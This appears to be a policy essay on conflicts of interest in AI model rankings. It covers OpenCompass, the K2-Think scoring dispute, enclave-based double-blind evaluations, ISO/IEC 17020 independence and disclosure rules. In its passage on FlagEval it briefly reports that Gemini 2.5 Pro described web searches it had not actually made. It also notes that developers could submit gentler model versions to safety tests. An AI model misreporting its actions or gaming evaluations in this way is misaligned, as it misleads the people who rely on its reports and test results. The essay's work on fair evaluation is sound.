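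Outside testing can also suffer from low effort. A tester with three days and restricted access may find less than the developer's own staff would in a month, and the developer can then cite the outsider's reassuring result. This is less of a problem for Intern models, because outsiders can download many of them and test them for as long as they like without asking permission. They could use tests from *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a frontier-risk benchmark by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and several partners.

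### How to spot a test that was too gentle

Readers need to know how hard the testers tried. The 2025 risk report gives some of this information. For its general tests of agents, it states a limit of 75 messages per task and allows five attempts on one of the two benchmarks. For the hacking challenges, it describes the tools and internet access each model had. The testers ran most of the other general tests with OpenCompass at its default settings, and reused scores from the OpenCompass leaderboard where they existed. Default settings treat models alike, but may not show any model's best performance.

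In the published scores, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b solved 34.5% of a set of programming olympiad problems, while the larger Qwen-3-32b solved only 17.3%. The larger model did better on nine of the other ten benchmarks, so the most likely explanation is that something in the setup held it back. Alibaba would have good reason to complain about this on a capability test, but not if the task had been writing malicious software, because a low score would then have made the larger model look safer.

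Outsiders could notice the anomaly only because the laboratory printed the whole table. Publishing the prompts and the full records of each attempt would reveal more, such as whether a model stopped early because a tool was broken. Some prompts for dangerous tasks are too risky to publish, but a tester can show them to a few trusted outsiders.

Reporting results at several levels of effort would also help. If a model solves 20% of tasks with one attempt, 35% with five and 36% with twenty, the testers have probably found most of what it can do with that setup. If the success rate is still rising steeply at twenty attempts, the reported figure is only a minimum. Testers who evaluate both their own model and competing models should give each the same number of attempts and spend equal time improving the instructions for each.

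Repeat tests by people with no stake in the model are the strongest check, because if a second team gets a much higher danger score with the same model, the first team missed something. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the conference, a leading one in AI, should make reproducibility a condition for these claims. The Shanghai laboratory could make a good start by testing Intern-S2 in the laboratory's own seven risk areas and publishing enough detail for others to try to get higher danger scores.

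## Checking by outsiders: re-runs, sealed tests and blind evaluation

The simplest way for outsiders to check a laboratory's test is to run it again. Someone who suspects that OpenCompass's marking rule treats one model's phrasing unfairly can download the toolkit, run the model on the same public benchmark, and read the answers the rule rejected. A re-run is more useful when the laboratory has published more about the original run.

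### Repeating OpenCompass's tests

Each run of the toolkit starts from a configuration file. *OpenCompass* explains that the file sets how to load the questions and word the prompt, whether to include solved examples, and how to clean up and mark the answers. Two people who use the same file to test the same downloaded model should get almost the same score, apart from the randomness in how a model picks its words.

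Outsiders can also check the marking without running a model, because OpenCompass has published millions of recorded answers. Marking these again would expose a biased marking rule but would not show whether a model would have answered better with different settings.

The paper's table of 52 models is harder to repeat exactly. The paper does not name the judge model, the number of attempts at each question, or the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses words. A reader can infer the number of attempts for some benchmarks. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and all 52 scores on it are multiples of 1/960 after rounding, as 32 attempts at each question would produce. The scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, are consistent with four attempts at each. A reader cannot infer the judge or the sampling settings from the scores, and would have to know which configuration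 files produced the table.

Another tester's results provide a rough check. The American agency CAISI ran two of the same benchmarks on GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and NIST published the scores:

| Benchmark | Tester | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | CAISI | 86.9 | 83.8 | 3.1 |
| GPQA | OpenCompass | 86.4 | 82.7 | 3.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | CAISI | 89.8 | 89.3 | 0.5 |
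| MMLU-Pro | OpenCompass | 86.2 | 84.3 | 1.9 |

Both models score lower on MMLU-Pro with OpenCompass, probably because the two testers used different prompts or marking. But the Shanghai laboratory puts the Chinese model slightly further behind GPT-5 than the American government does, so this comparison shows no sign that the laboratory favours Chinese models.

Tests of commercial models are hard to repeat because the developer can change or withdraw the model. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard avoided this problem by ranking only models that anyone could download. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the leaderboard tested 4,576 models on six benchmarks with a public toolkit. It also published every result permanently, so developers could not hide bad scores. It stopped taking submissions in March 2025.

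A re-run can catch a faulty marking rule, a careless setup or an invented score, but not contamination, because a model that has memorised the test will get the same inflated score every time. It also doesn't help if the publisher chose benchmarks that suit its own model.

### The dispute over K2-Think

In September 2025 MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university, released K2-Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) reported in *K2-Think* that it was the best open model at competition mathematics, ahead of much larger ones. Researchers at ETH Zurich re-examined the results that year and objected that the tests were contaminated and the comparisons uneven. None of the four mathematics tests was MBZUAI's own, so the dispute is about how it used other people's tests.

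Outsiders can check much of the complaint about comparisons using MBZUAI's own figures. When K2-Think receives a question, an external model writes a plan for answering it. K2-Think then writes three answers, and an external model compares them in pairs and picks the best. The rival models had no such help and each gave one answer. K2-Think's count of 32 billion parameters does not include the external model.

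Cheng and colleagues did publish K2-Think's scores without the plan and the choice of three answers, though only for each test separately. Their headline figure divides the number of correct answers by the total number of questions. Applying the same formula to the unaided scores gives:

(30 × 86.26 + 30 × 77.72 + 30 × 66.46 + 173 × 56.74) / 263 = 63.6

| System | Headline score, all 263 questions pooled | Average of the four tests, equally weighted |
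|---|---|---|
| K2-Think with external help | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| Nemotron 32B (NVIDIA) | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 |
| K2-Think without external help | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 63.0 | 70.2 |

Without help, K2-Think drops from first to fifth of these six entries, behind a rival of the same size. Picking the best of three answers by itself added 3.2 points, and would probably have raised the rivals' scores too.

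The weighting also favoured K2-Think. Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 of the 263 questions, so it makes up two-thirds of the pooled score, and it is the only one of the four tests on which K2-Think beat every open rival. If the tests counted equally, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1 would both have finished ahead of K2-Think, even with the external help it received. Pooling questions is a normal way to combine tests of different lengths, so the weighting is easier to defend than the unequal help.

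Some rivals' scores may also have been too low. On AIME 2025, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 120B a score of 84.6, whereas OpenCompass gave it 93.4 at high effort. They gave the smaller GPT-OSS model 74.6, and OpenCompass gave it 87.9. For GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two sources agree to within three points. Cheng and colleagues label GPT-5 and o3 as "High" but give no effort level for the GPT-OSS models, so they may have run these at a lower one. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS 120B scored about the same in both sources on Humanity's Last Exam. Replacing GPT-OSS 120B's AIME 2025 score with the one from OpenCompass would raise its headline score to 68.2, just above K2-Think's.

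Cheng and colleagues also make a mistake in their discussion of programming. They write that K2-Think significantly outperformed the smaller GPT-OSS model on LiveCodeBench, and give that model a score of 42.20. That score belongs to a Qwen model, and their own table lists the GPT-OSS model at 73.22, well above K2-Think's 63.97.

The contamination complaint is harder to judge from the scores. K2-Think's lead over GPT-OSS 120B is about two questions out of 263, so a few leaked questions could have created it. But MBZUAI trained the model on public datasets, including Guru, which has nearly 92,000 problems, and anyone can search these for test questions.

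MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) introduced a larger successor in January, built on the university's own base model. It doesn't mention the ETH Zurich group but addresses some of the same problems. It lists "decontamination against key evaluation benchmarks" among the improvements to Guru, which suggests that the earlier version wasn't checked thoroughly enough. It also leaves out two of the old model's scores to avoid an inconsistent comparison, and reports tests by an outside firm, Artificial Analysis.

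### Testers that train no models

Artificial Analysis runs the same set of tests on models from many developers, so a developer cannot give its own model three attempts and every other model only one. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes its main ranking, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted areas: office work, programming, science and general ability. It also gives the weight of each test, the number of repeats and, for several tests, the prompts and answer-extraction rules.

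Outside testing deals with the conflict of interest that comes from ranking one's own model, and it can also produce more specific findings than a developer would choose to advertise. MBZUAI reports that Artificial Analysis found a hallucination rate of 52% for K2 Think V2 on a test of factual knowledge. This was a big improvement on the 89% for the model it was built on, but still high.

A test can be unfair even when every model runs under the same settings. A limit on answer length can lower the score of a model that reasons at length, and the Shanghai laboratory's default settings seem to have held back one of Alibaba's models in the laboratory's risk tests. Outsiders also can't repeat all of Artificial Analysis' work, because five of its nine tests, with 60% of the weight, are private. It runs four of the nine, with 45% of the weight, only once per model.

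An independent tester also needs an income. The methodology has no section on funding, and MBZUAI doesn't say whether it paid for its evaluation. If developers pay the tester, its position is similar to that of data vendors that rank their own clients, although the tester has no model to promote. Funding from people who use the rankings to choose a model would be better, because they want accurate scores.

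A specialist tester may have more reason to keep its tests up to date. Artificial Analysis now lists five of the six benchmarks on OpenCompass's academic leaderboard as "legacy" tests, including AIME 2025 and MMLU-Pro. Outsiders can easily re-run an old public test, but by the time many have done so, developers may have trained on it.

### Hidden and fresh questions

C-Eval, a Chinese-language test of academic subjects, kept its test set private for about two years. Developers ran their own models on the questions and uploaded the answers for C-Eval's team to score, so presumably only the answer key was secret. This made it harder to train on the test by accident, but a determined developer could have paid people to work out the answers. The team ran only some of the ranked models itself, and marked those with an asterisk.

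On 26 July 2025, C-Eval's *Leaderboard* (2025) announced that the team would release the test set and stop updating the ranking. Anyone can now check a model on C-Eval without the team's help. But a high score is weaker evidence of ability if the model was trained after the release, because its training data may have included the test questions.

A large question bank can last longer if each run uses only a small part of it. In *LLMEval-3*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) draw a new test for every run from a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions. They used the bank to follow nearly 50 models over 20 months.

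Suppose each run draws 1,000 questions from a pool of 220,000, and a developer secretly keeps all the questions sent to its model. On average, the next run would repeat only four or five of them (1,000 × 1,000 / 220,000), which could raise the model's score by at most half a percentage point. Training on questions of the same type would help the developer more, and sampling doesn't prevent that.

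Drawing new questions also adds luck, since one model may get an easier set than another. If two models that each answer 70% of questions correctly on average take different 1,000-question tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues use a relative ranking system to make comparisons fairer and report that the rankings are stable. An AI judge marks the answers and agrees with human experts 90% of the time.

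BAAI has tried writing and collecting new questions. *LRM-Eval* reports FlagEval's 2025 evaluation of reasoning models, which used questions from university course materials, recent programming contests, new word puzzles in the style of an American radio show, and long scientific papers. The team ran every prompt four times and reported the spread as well as the average. It also released the code and the models' written reasoning, in which it had found some odd behaviour. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described web searches it had not made.

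Models may later train on questions like these, because the solutions to programming contests soon appear online and BAAI published its new visual benchmark. The evaluation is therefore most informative about models that finished training before the questions existed.

Both methods keep questions away from outside developers, but somebody else has to hold them. With C-Eval, readers had to trust the team not to pass on the answers, and with LLMEval-3 they have to trust whoever controls the question bank. The FrontierMath dispute showed how this can go wrong when the holder of a test has obligations that readers do not know about. Epoch AI acknowledged that even when it announced OpenAI's involvement, it did not explain what OpenAI owned and could see. If BAAI writes new questions and tests its own model on them, BAAI may be the only developer that has already seen them.

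### How double-blind evaluation works

A tester with private questions for a private model can either send the questions to the developer's servers and risk a leak, or ask for a copy of the model, which the developer will usually refuse. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and several partners had found a way to avoid both options.

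The method uses a *secure enclave*, a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt everything held in memory. The chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read what is inside. The chip can also produce a signed *hash* of the software it is running. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code.

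Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the evaluation, and one of them rents the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash and checks that it matches the software they agreed to use.
3. If their programs have to work closely together, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise on.
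4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and the marking code. Both uploads are encrypted.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, but the enclave checks that these use only approved functions, such as adding numbers, which can't send data outside.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

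In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows from a public biology dataset.

The 2026 pilot tested a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in two separate evaluations. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software for both. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one with safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

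The MLCommons prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to dangerous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. For the pilot, AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts itself, and its staff decrypted and assessed the answers.

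The pilot showed that the procedure worked, but Trask and colleagues report no safety scores, so it is not evidence that Gemini is safe. They cite an earlier NVIDIA figure that this kind of hardware adds less than 5% to computation. Most of the work went into legal agreements and code review.

### What the pilot left to trust

The guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together to break it. In the pilot, Google provided the cloud and owned the model. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software the enclave was running, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company. The tester therefore relied partly on the developer to confirm that the developer couldn't see the questions. Another company's cloud would be better for a test that people had reason to dispute.

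AVERI also could not inspect all of the code that ran Gemini, because some of it used Google's private functions and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders could not build an exact copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code, because each build includes private signing keys.

There is no sign that Google used any of these gaps to see the questions. But half of the technical report's thirty authors are affiliated with Google, and OpenMined lists Google among its early funders, so the evidence that the system works comes largely from people with a stake in it.

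The enclave also doesn't show that the tested model is the one the public uses. A developer could upload a more cautious version for a safety test, much as Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena. The developer could reduce this risk by publishing a hash of the model before the test and using the same files for its public service, but outsiders would still need a way to check that the service uses those files.

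### When the tester and the developer are the same body

Double-blind evaluation would do little about the conflict of interest when the Shanghai laboratory tests an Intern model on its own private questions. The enclave protects two parties from each other, but here the laboratory has both the questions and the model. Encrypting the questions during the test doesn't help, because the people who wrote them already know them.

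An enclave would make OpenCompass's question bank more secure, but it wouldn't make the comparison between Intern and its rivals fairer. It could even increase the laboratory's advantage, because it would stop the makers of commercial models from seeing the questions during a test while leaving the laboratory's own access unchanged.

The method would help if another organisation wrote and held the questions. That organisation could test a released Intern model without an enclave, by downloading the files and running the test on its own computers. An enclave would be useful for testing a model the laboratory had not yet released, or for ranking Intern alongside closed models from companies that refuse to hand over their files.

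### A shared examination with supervisors

*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes that no single institution should control the test. The test would work like a supervised exam, such as a university entrance exam or a bar exam. A network of "validators" from different organisations would write the questions and review one another's work. Every model would run in the same sealed environment, with a signed record of everything that went in and out.

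In each round the organisers would replace some questions and release old ones for research. Any team could enter by paying for the computing time. A prototype called PeerBench is already online and is meant to supplement open benchmarks.

To stop anyone from secretly changing the test, validators would publish hashes of the questions and answers beforehand. If someone changed an answer after seeing the scores, the hash would no longer match. The organisers would later reveal a random selection for other validators to check. If someone had changed 10 of the 500 answers and the validators opened 50, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Anyone who cheated in several rounds would probably get caught.

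Hashes can't show whether a validator passed the questions to a colleague who trains models, but splitting the question-writing among contributors limits how much a leak can raise a score. If BAAI wrote a tenth of the questions and its model did 20 points better on those than it should have, its total would rise by only two points. The organisers could remove that gain by leaving out each contributor's questions when they score its own model. Two developers could still swap questions secretly, and the proposed penalties would work only if somebody discovered the swap.

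The proposal also relies on reputation scores to give less weight to poor or dishonest contributors. This could work well with many unconnected validators, but few organisations have the expertise to write very hard questions, and many of them train models or work with companies that do. A few large laboratories could again end up with most of the influence.

A simpler option is for a government agency to supervise the tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a new programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a sealed environment, with the same scoring for all. NIST has no model of its own to favour, but the programme is still in its initial phase, and participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

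## Rules on separation, disclosure and accreditation

Outsiders can re-run OpenCompass's public tests without permission, but for its private question bank they depend on what the Shanghai laboratory discloses and whom it gives access. Rules could settle some of this in advance by requiring the publisher of a ranking to declare its interests, exclude its own models, separate its testers from its developers, or stop either training models or publishing rankings. Other professions already have similar rules, and AI evaluators have begun to copy them, though mostly with private companies in mind.

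### What a useful disclosure would contain

Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their business with the developers they rank. A public laboratory has few customers, so its statement would have to cover more than money. For OpenCompass it might start like this:

| Subject | Already public | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Own models | The laboratory trains the Intern series | Which Intern models the team tested privately, and why it left some out |
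| Partners | SenseTime helped to develop the first two generations of InternLM | Current joint projects, and whether partners have a say in the rankings |
| Funders | The city of Shanghai launched the laboratory | Amounts, conditions, and whether any funder sees results early |
| Staff | Twelve of the thirty authors of the 2026 paper are also credited on InternLM2 | Who works on both testing and training now |
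| Private questions | The bank holds more than 100,000 | Who can read them |
| Judge models | CompassJudger started from Alibaba's Qwen | Whether a judge used for a ranking also helped to train a ranked model |

Anyone can compile the middle column from papers and press releases in a few days, but a buyer who looks at a ranking for five minutes won't do so. Only the laboratory can fill in the last column.

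Neither OpenCompass nor FlagEval appears to publish such a statement, and their papers do not fill the gap.

A good disclosure policy can be short. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the one medical journal editors use is about a page long. PNAS asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months. A similar period would suit a laboratory whose researchers move between projects, because someone who chose Intern's training data last year and now writes test questions knows as much as someone who does both at once.

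The need for secrecy does little to prevent disclosure. According to UK AISI, its Canadian counterpart recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material, such as datasets on biological weapons. The Shanghai laboratory could likewise name the teams with access to its question bank without publishing the questions.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Readers can learn from a disclosure that a score may be too high, but not by how much. Disclosure can even make the bias worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When the guessers knew this, these advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.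 The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, or wanted to offset the discount they expected.

Unlike a stranger who gives advice about a jar of coins, a laboratory may have a reputation to protect. Disclosure can also discourage people from entering a conflict in the first place. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict tended to avoid it if they would have to disclose it. The judge that marked SafeWork-R1's jailbreak results had also helped to train the model. A laboratory that had to print this beside the score might well look for another judge.

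### Stepping aside

Two American heart associations treat a guideline writer as conflicted if the writer has ties to a company whose product competes with one in the guideline. Bak-Coleman reports that such a writer may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar arrangement for benchmarks, the Shanghai laboratory could write questions and debate the marking rules, but another institution would mark the Intern models and publish their scores.

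A simpler option would be for the laboratory to leave its own models out, as it did in its 2026 text table. This would work as a safeguard only if the laboratory declared it as a rule for every ranking and applied it to close partners such as SenseTime.

Even then, the laboratory would have an interest in how its rivals did. If it were about to release a model for scientists, it would benefit from a ranking in which the leading science model scored badly, whether or not its own model was included.

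### Walls inside the laboratory

Financial firms put "Chinese walls" between divisions whose interests conflict, and Bansal and Maini suggest that AI evaluators do the same. Under such a rule, the people at the Shanghai laboratory who write and mark private tests would not train models, and a log would record everyone who opened the question bank. The rule would have to cover judge models as well as the whole question bank, and impose a waiting period on anyone who moved between the teams.

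Separating testers from developers within a laboratory would fit badly with the OpenCompass team's goal of "integrated training and evaluation". The two groups would also still have the same director, which is a harder problem. Testers who know that their director hopes for a good result may favour the laboratory's models without being told to.

Outsiders can't see whether an internal wall works, so the laboratory would need a way to show them. For example, an outside custodian could add 100 multiple-choice questions about invented facts, such as the birthplace of a chemist who never existed, to the benchmark's question bank and choose one of the four options at random as the "correct" answer to each. A model that had never seen these questions should pick the chosen answer about 25 times. It would do so 40 or more times by chance in fewer than one in 500 trials, so that result would strongly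 suggest that the model had trained on the question bank. This check would not detect informal hints between colleagues.

### Where a dual-role laboratory fits in ISO/IEC 17020

Safety inspectors already have a scheme for grading independence in ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that inspect things such as gas cylinders, electrical installations and vehicles. National accreditation bodies check whether inspectors meet the standard. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, the current edition came out on 27 March 2026, and inspectors accredited under the 2012 edition have three years to move to it.

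Ranking AI models has a lot in common with inspection, though it is not inspection in the usual sense. Nothing obliges OpenCompass or FlagEval to follow the inspection standard, ISO 17020. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from CITA, an association of vehicle inspectors, explains that the new definition of inspection combines measurement with professional judgement. All inspectors must be impartial, but they can have different degrees of independence.

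The 2012 edition had three types of inspection body. Type A was an independent third party. Type B was an in-house department that supplied inspection services "only to its parent organization", in the wording reproduced by SafetyCulture. OpenCompass publishes rankings for everyone, so it would not have qualified as type B. The closest match was type C. A type C body could be part of an organisation that made the items it inspected, and it could also serve others. ISO (2026) has since reduced the types to two, A and non-A.

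The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by NATA, Australia's accreditation body, sets out the new conditions for type A inspection bodies. A type A body may not design, make, supply, own or use the items it inspects "or similar competitive items", and may not be part of a legal entity that does. The Shanghai laboratory and BAAI both make AI models, so neither could be a type A body when it ranks models that compete with its own.

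The phrase about competitive items is new, and it affects whether a laboratory can claim independence by declining to evaluate its own models. Under the old wording, the Shanghai laboratory might have argued that it was independent when it compared Gemini with GLM, because it had made neither. The new wording rules out that argument, because the laboratory's own model, Intern, competes with both. Accreditors were sceptical of such arguments even before the change. European Accreditation, which publishes the agreed answers of national accreditors, considered a firm that inspected cleanrooms and also adjusted their ventilation. The accreditors replied that if the two activities conflicted, the firm's offer not to inspect its own ventilation customers would not make it type A.

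A dual-role laboratory is therefore type non-A. Bodies of this type must separate responsibility for inspection from responsibility for their other work, and the same person may not both design and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it. The general rules also forbid paying inspectors in a way that influences results, and require an inspection body to show how it has removed or reduced any threat to its impartiality.

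The Shanghai laboratory has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether OpenCompass would meet these conditions. For example, when OpenCompass ranks an InternVL model, the testers would have to be different people from the developers, and the public author lists are not enough to confirm this. The 2026 table for text models includes no Intern model, so nobody could have tested a model they had designed, but the duty to separate responsibilities would still apply.

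State ownership makes it harder to resolve the conflict by turning OpenCompass or FlagEval into a separate organisation. A type A body may not share an owner with a manufacturer unless the owner cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. If the city of Beijing controlled both BAAI and a newly independent FlagEval, the city would have to have no influence over FlagEval's results for FlagEval to qualify as type A. European Accreditation confirmed under the old edition that government inspectors must also meet the type A conditions.

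The new edition also requires a type A body to be independent of purchasers and regulators. The American agency CAISI trains no models, but it is part of a government that buys AI and restricts trade in it, so CAISI might also have trouble qualifying.

Accreditation would give readers an outside check on how a laboratory organises its testing. It would not show that the questions were good or the weights sensible, and a type non-A body can be accredited while it continues to inspect its parent's products. The main benefit of accreditation for a ranking might be the label, because readers would learn much more about OpenCompass from "type non-A" than from "fair, open, and reproducible".

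### The case for full separation, and its costs

The workshop participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted separate organisations to support and audit a model. They went further, at least for assessments of dangerous systems, and pointed to independent verification and validation, in which a separate organisation checks an engineering project's work, and to product testers such as Underwriters Laboratories. The paper also suggests assigning evaluators at random so that developers can't choose a sympathetic one.

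The usual reply is that the people who built a model know best how to test it. CAISI's mathematics tests give this some support, since GLM-5.2 did better with its developer's prompt. Some of the workshop's participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk assessment and outsiders to check, challenge or extend it. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "in appropriate contexts".

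But CAISI's experience also shows that a tester can use a developer's knowledge without letting the developer score the test. The Shanghai laboratory could likewise send its recommended settings for Intern to an outside tester.

Separation can also limit a tester's access. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise while a company is still using the model internally. This objection is strong for safety tests but weak for a ranking of general ability, because a hospital choosing a model will use the finished version.

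Independent evaluators also need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies contribute to a common fund, so that no developer pays its own examiner directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Either arrangement could fund rankings as well as safety assessments, though companies might be less willing to fund a ranking that places them low.

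It is easier to separate the software than the institutions. The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse PanEval* describes a European testing platform that builds on BAAI's FlagEval but has its own code and development plans. The foundation calls this a "de-risking" strategy. Europeans can use BAAI's engineering without relying on its rankings. They still need to check any marking rules they take from FlagEval, but they can change the ones they dislike.

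Full separation would harm the public most in languages such as Burmese, where AI Singapore might have to choose between training a model and writing a test.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

AI evaluators have also written their own standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs.

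Under AEF-1, a system's developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over its evaluator. The Shanghai laboratory could meet this condition when testing Zhipu's GLM, as long as Zhipu had no control over the laboratory, but not when testing an Intern model, because it is also that model's developer. The checklist also includes a question about whether any evaluation staff work for the developer's direct competitors. The laboratory would have to answer yes, but Bak-Coleman notes that the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

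AEF-1 is therefore more lenient than the inspection standard towards a laboratory that trains models and ranks only those of its rivals. Such a laboratory would not qualify for type A status under the inspection standard, but AEF-1 mainly requires it to disclose the conflict.

The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators working inside AI companies not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These conditions are sensible, but the ownership rule, read literally, would not exclude an evaluator that belonged to the Shanghai laboratory or BAAI, because both are public research institutes.

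Even an evaluator that trains no models may not be fully independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve members share funders and staff with the AI industry. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested the year before, would be one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so they are evidence of a possible conflict of interest, not of a biased assessment.

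### Rules in Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most powerful models, it calls for developers to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. The code does not fully settle who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on that question.

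In the United States, New York plans to have its state research centre do some testing to check AI companies' work rather than rely on their claims, as Shanklin (2026) reported on 10 November in *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

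All three measures concern developers and their own models, and none appears to set conditions for publishing a ranking of other people's models. The European code could apply to the Shanghai laboratory if it offered a powerful enough model in Europe and signed up, but the laboratory would still not have to say who can read OpenCompass's private questions.

Lawmakers are understandably more worried about dangerous models than about misleading leaderboards, which are a smaller problem. A law on leaderboards might discourage universities and volunteers from publishing useful tests. Buyers could achieve some of the same effect without a law by refusing to rely on rankings whose publishers don't disclose their interests.

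### Access to a developer and evidence about its models

Several of these measures would give outsiders more access to AI companies. But an evaluator with a desk at a company may still learn nothing that helps the public judge its model. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws this distinction in its title.

Outside assessors may get less access than a company promised. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but objected that the agreements did not give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

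Even full access is of limited use if the company has made no claims specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims, and that evaluators test them and report publicly.

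The Shanghai laboratory both trains models and publishes benchmarks, and readers lack a claim about its fairness that they can check. Lack of access is seldom the main problem, because the laboratory has complete access to its own models and outsiders can download many of them. "OpenCompass is fair" is too vague. "No one who trained Intern-S2 has opened the question bank since January" would be much better, because an auditor could compare the access log with the list of people who worked on the model. The auditor would still have to consider whether anyone had copied questions without leaving a record.

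### Remedies for each route to distortion

A laboratory could adopt some of these remedies on its own, while others need an outside party. None of them requires proof that the laboratory has distorted a ranking.

| Route to distortion | What the laboratory can do alone | What an outsider can do | What neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on private test questions | Keep training teams away from the whole bank and log who opens it | Hold the questions and plant traps among them | Hints that colleagues pass on in conversation |
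| Training on similar questions | Keep question writers out of model training | Write new questions in a different style | Practice on similar public tests |
| Choosing tests and weights that suit its own model | Announce both before scoring any model | Make the choice, or recalculate the ranking with other weights | Any choice suits some models better than others |
| Lenient marking of its own model | Publish the rules, and never use a judge that helped to train a ranked model | Mark the recorded answers again with unrelated judges | Preferences that most judges share |
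| Leaving models out, or entering the best of many versions | List every version tested, and follow one rule for its own models | Test the laboratory's models separately | Private tests that nobody reports |
| Favouring a partner's model | Name the partner beside the score | Score partners' models | Disputes over who counts as a partner |
| Pressure from the state | Publish funders' conditions | Repeat the test under another government | The other government's own preferences |
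| Testing its own model's dangers too gently | Report the attempts, tools and time for every model | Try to get a higher danger score | Dangers that both teams miss |
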